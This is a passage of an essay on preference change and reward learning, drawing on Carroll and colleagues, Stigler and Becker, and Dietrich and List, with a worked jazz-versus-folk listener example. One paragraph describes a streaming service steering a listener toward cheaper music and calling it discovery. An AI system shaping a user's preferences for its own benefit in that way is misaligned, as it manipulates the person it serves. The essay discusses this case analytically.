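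If feelings do settle what someone wants, the question about the listener becomes more definite (own derivation). She was learning if an evening of folk in January would have felt as good to her as one does in June, and otherwise her taste drifted. But wants and feelings can differ. Derek, in the example from Carroll and colleagues, has an ambition to write poetry even though it wouldn't make him happy. We couldn't tell from a full record of his feelings whether the ambition was a mistake.

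The stance view also makes it hard to criticise an observer who picks a convenient interpretation (own derivation). Suppose the streaming service pays less for folk than for jazz, so it steers the listener towards folk and says it helped her discover her taste. If there is no fact about whether she discovered or acquired the taste, the service's claim is not false. We can object only that the service doesn't interpret her the way people normally interpret each other, or that its purpose is bad.

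### Holding tastes stable

Some economists treat the question as one of method. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), Stigler and Becker proposed explaining behaviour as though tastes were stable over time and much the same for everyone. Under this rule, when behaviour changes, the economist should look for the cause in prices, incomes or accumulated experience. Because tastes are not directly observable, an economist without the rule could explain any change by saying that tastes changed, and would have no reason to look for a better explanation. Someone who follows the rule can still accept that tastes sometimes change.

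One of their examples is music. In their model, what people want is the appreciation of music, which they produce from listening time and from skill they have built up through earlier listening:

$$\text{appreciation}_t = f(\text{listening time}_t,\ \text{skill}_t).$$

As a person's skill grows, they get more appreciation from an hour of music. They may therefore spend more time on music even though they value appreciation as much as before.

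The listener's switch to folk could have the same explanation (own derivation). Suppose an evening of jazz gives her 0.6 units of appreciation, and an evening of folk gives her 0.4 plus 0.05 for each time she has heard folk before. After she has heard it five times at a friend's house, an evening of folk would give her 0.65, so she would switch.

This explanation does not fit neatly under either account. She was right to prefer jazz in January, because folk gave her less then, so she did not discover something that had been true all along. But her desire for appreciation never changed. Her reward drifted if we define it over records, although if we define it over appreciation, it stayed fixed and she became better at getting it. The answer also matters to a friend thinking of pushing her to play folk in the first week. The friend would make her worse off for a few evenings and better off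 after that. If she plays folk every evening from the start, she loses 0.5 units in total over the first four evenings, breaks even on the fifth and has made up the loss by the ninth.

Callahan (2001), in an article also called *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, finds Stigler and Becker's view startling. He quotes their claim that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people", and points out that in ordinary speech, someone who liked chocolate ice cream last year and vanilla this year has changed tastes. His objection is not a serious problem for a rule of method, because economists can use a word differently from everyone else.

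A more serious objection is that accumulated experience can also explain anything (own derivation). If nobody measures the listener's skill, an economist can give it whatever value her choices require. Suppose the economist sets her skill with each genre equal to the twin's drifting reward for it, and sets her appreciation each evening equal to that skill. A fixed desire for appreciation then produces every choice that the drifting taste would have produced, so the economist has only renamed the drift.

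Extra assumptions can also protect the explanation from awkward evidence. If the listener plans ahead, knows how folk will grow on her and expects to listen for more than nine evenings, she should play it from the start. If she doesn't play it then, the economist can add that she didn't know it would grow on her, which brings learning back in. The explanation becomes testable only when the economist measures her experience, such as by counting the hours of folk she has heard, and says in advance how it affects appreciation. A switch to folk by someone who had never heard any would then count against it. Even if the explanation passed such tests, the economist would have used the rule only to decide where to look first.

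### Fundamental and derived preferences

Perhaps the listener's preferences both changed and stayed the same, because the word "preference" covers two things. Carroll and colleagues cite Dietrich and List (2013) on whether to treat changes in "derived" preferences differently from changes in "fundamental" ones. A fundamental preference is about what someone wants for its own sake, while a derived preference also depends on what they believe will bring it about. The strength of a derived preference is the reward the person expects given their current beliefs, so new information can reverse it without changing their fundamental preferences. Someone who takes an umbrella after hearing a forecast of rain now prefers to carry one, but they wanted to stay dry all along.

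On the learning account, only the listener's derived preference changed, from jazz to folk, while on the drift account her fundamental preference changed too. So two people can agree about everything that happened to her and still disagree about whether her preferences changed, because one may be talking about which records she prefers and the other about what she wants from them. They can settle the disagreement by saying which they mean.

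The objection is that we have no agreed way of saying which preferences are fundamental (own derivation). Suppose the listener used to choose jazz because she found it calming, and now chooses folk because she no longer cares about calm. If she wanted calm for its own sake, her fundamental preference changed. But perhaps she wanted calm only because she believed it helped her sleep, and has since read that it doesn't. Then her wish for calm was derived from her wish for sleep, which never changed. If we go further and say that a good life is the only thing she wants for its own sake, nearly every change in her behaviour is a change in her beliefs about how to get one. If we instead treat her preferences among records as fundamental, every change in which records she prefers is a change in a fundamental preference. So the same history can count as learning or as drift, depending on which preferences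 we treat as fundamental.

Carroll and colleagues argue that even a system that models beliefs separately from preferences needs a normative stance, since its designers must decide which beliefs should count. Separating the two in the first place also takes a normative assumption, because behaviour alone is compatible with any reward function.

### Is there one true reward?

Carroll and colleagues doubt that each person has a true reward function, fixed or changing, that better methods would eventually find. In their models of changing rewards, they found no single correct way to combine what a person wants at different times, and they cite philosophers who have reached similar conclusions. They also argue that even if a true reward function exists, we probably cannot discover it.

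There are two possible ways to learn a person's true reward. One is to infer it from what they say and do, correcting for all their biases and inconsistencies. This would require an accurate model of human error. The usual assumption of Boltzmann-rational choice is clearly wrong as a description of people, and nobody can learn the errors from behaviour without further assumptions. The other way is to enable people to report their true reward directly, but nobody could come close to meeting the conditions that philosophers have proposed for this. In 1952, Roderick Firth described an "ideal observer" whose reactions would settle moral questions, and he held that such an observer would have to be omniscient.

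Carroll and colleagues therefore use a practical definition, in which a person's reward function at a given time is whatever the best available method would infer about how they would evaluate each possible event at that time. By this definition, people's rewards certainly change, and the clearest case would be assessing the same person 80 years apart.

There is then a fact about whether the listener's reward changed, but it depends on the method (own derivation). If this year's best method cannot separate her beliefs from her tastes, it classifies her response to a persuasive review as a change in reward. If a better method next year can separate them, it may classify the same response as learning only. Her reward would have changed by this year's standard but not by next year's, although nothing about her was different.

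Carroll and colleagues think that even a perfect method could find changes that no single reward function explains, unless the function takes the person's whole history as an input. But such a function would count as fixed however much the person changed.
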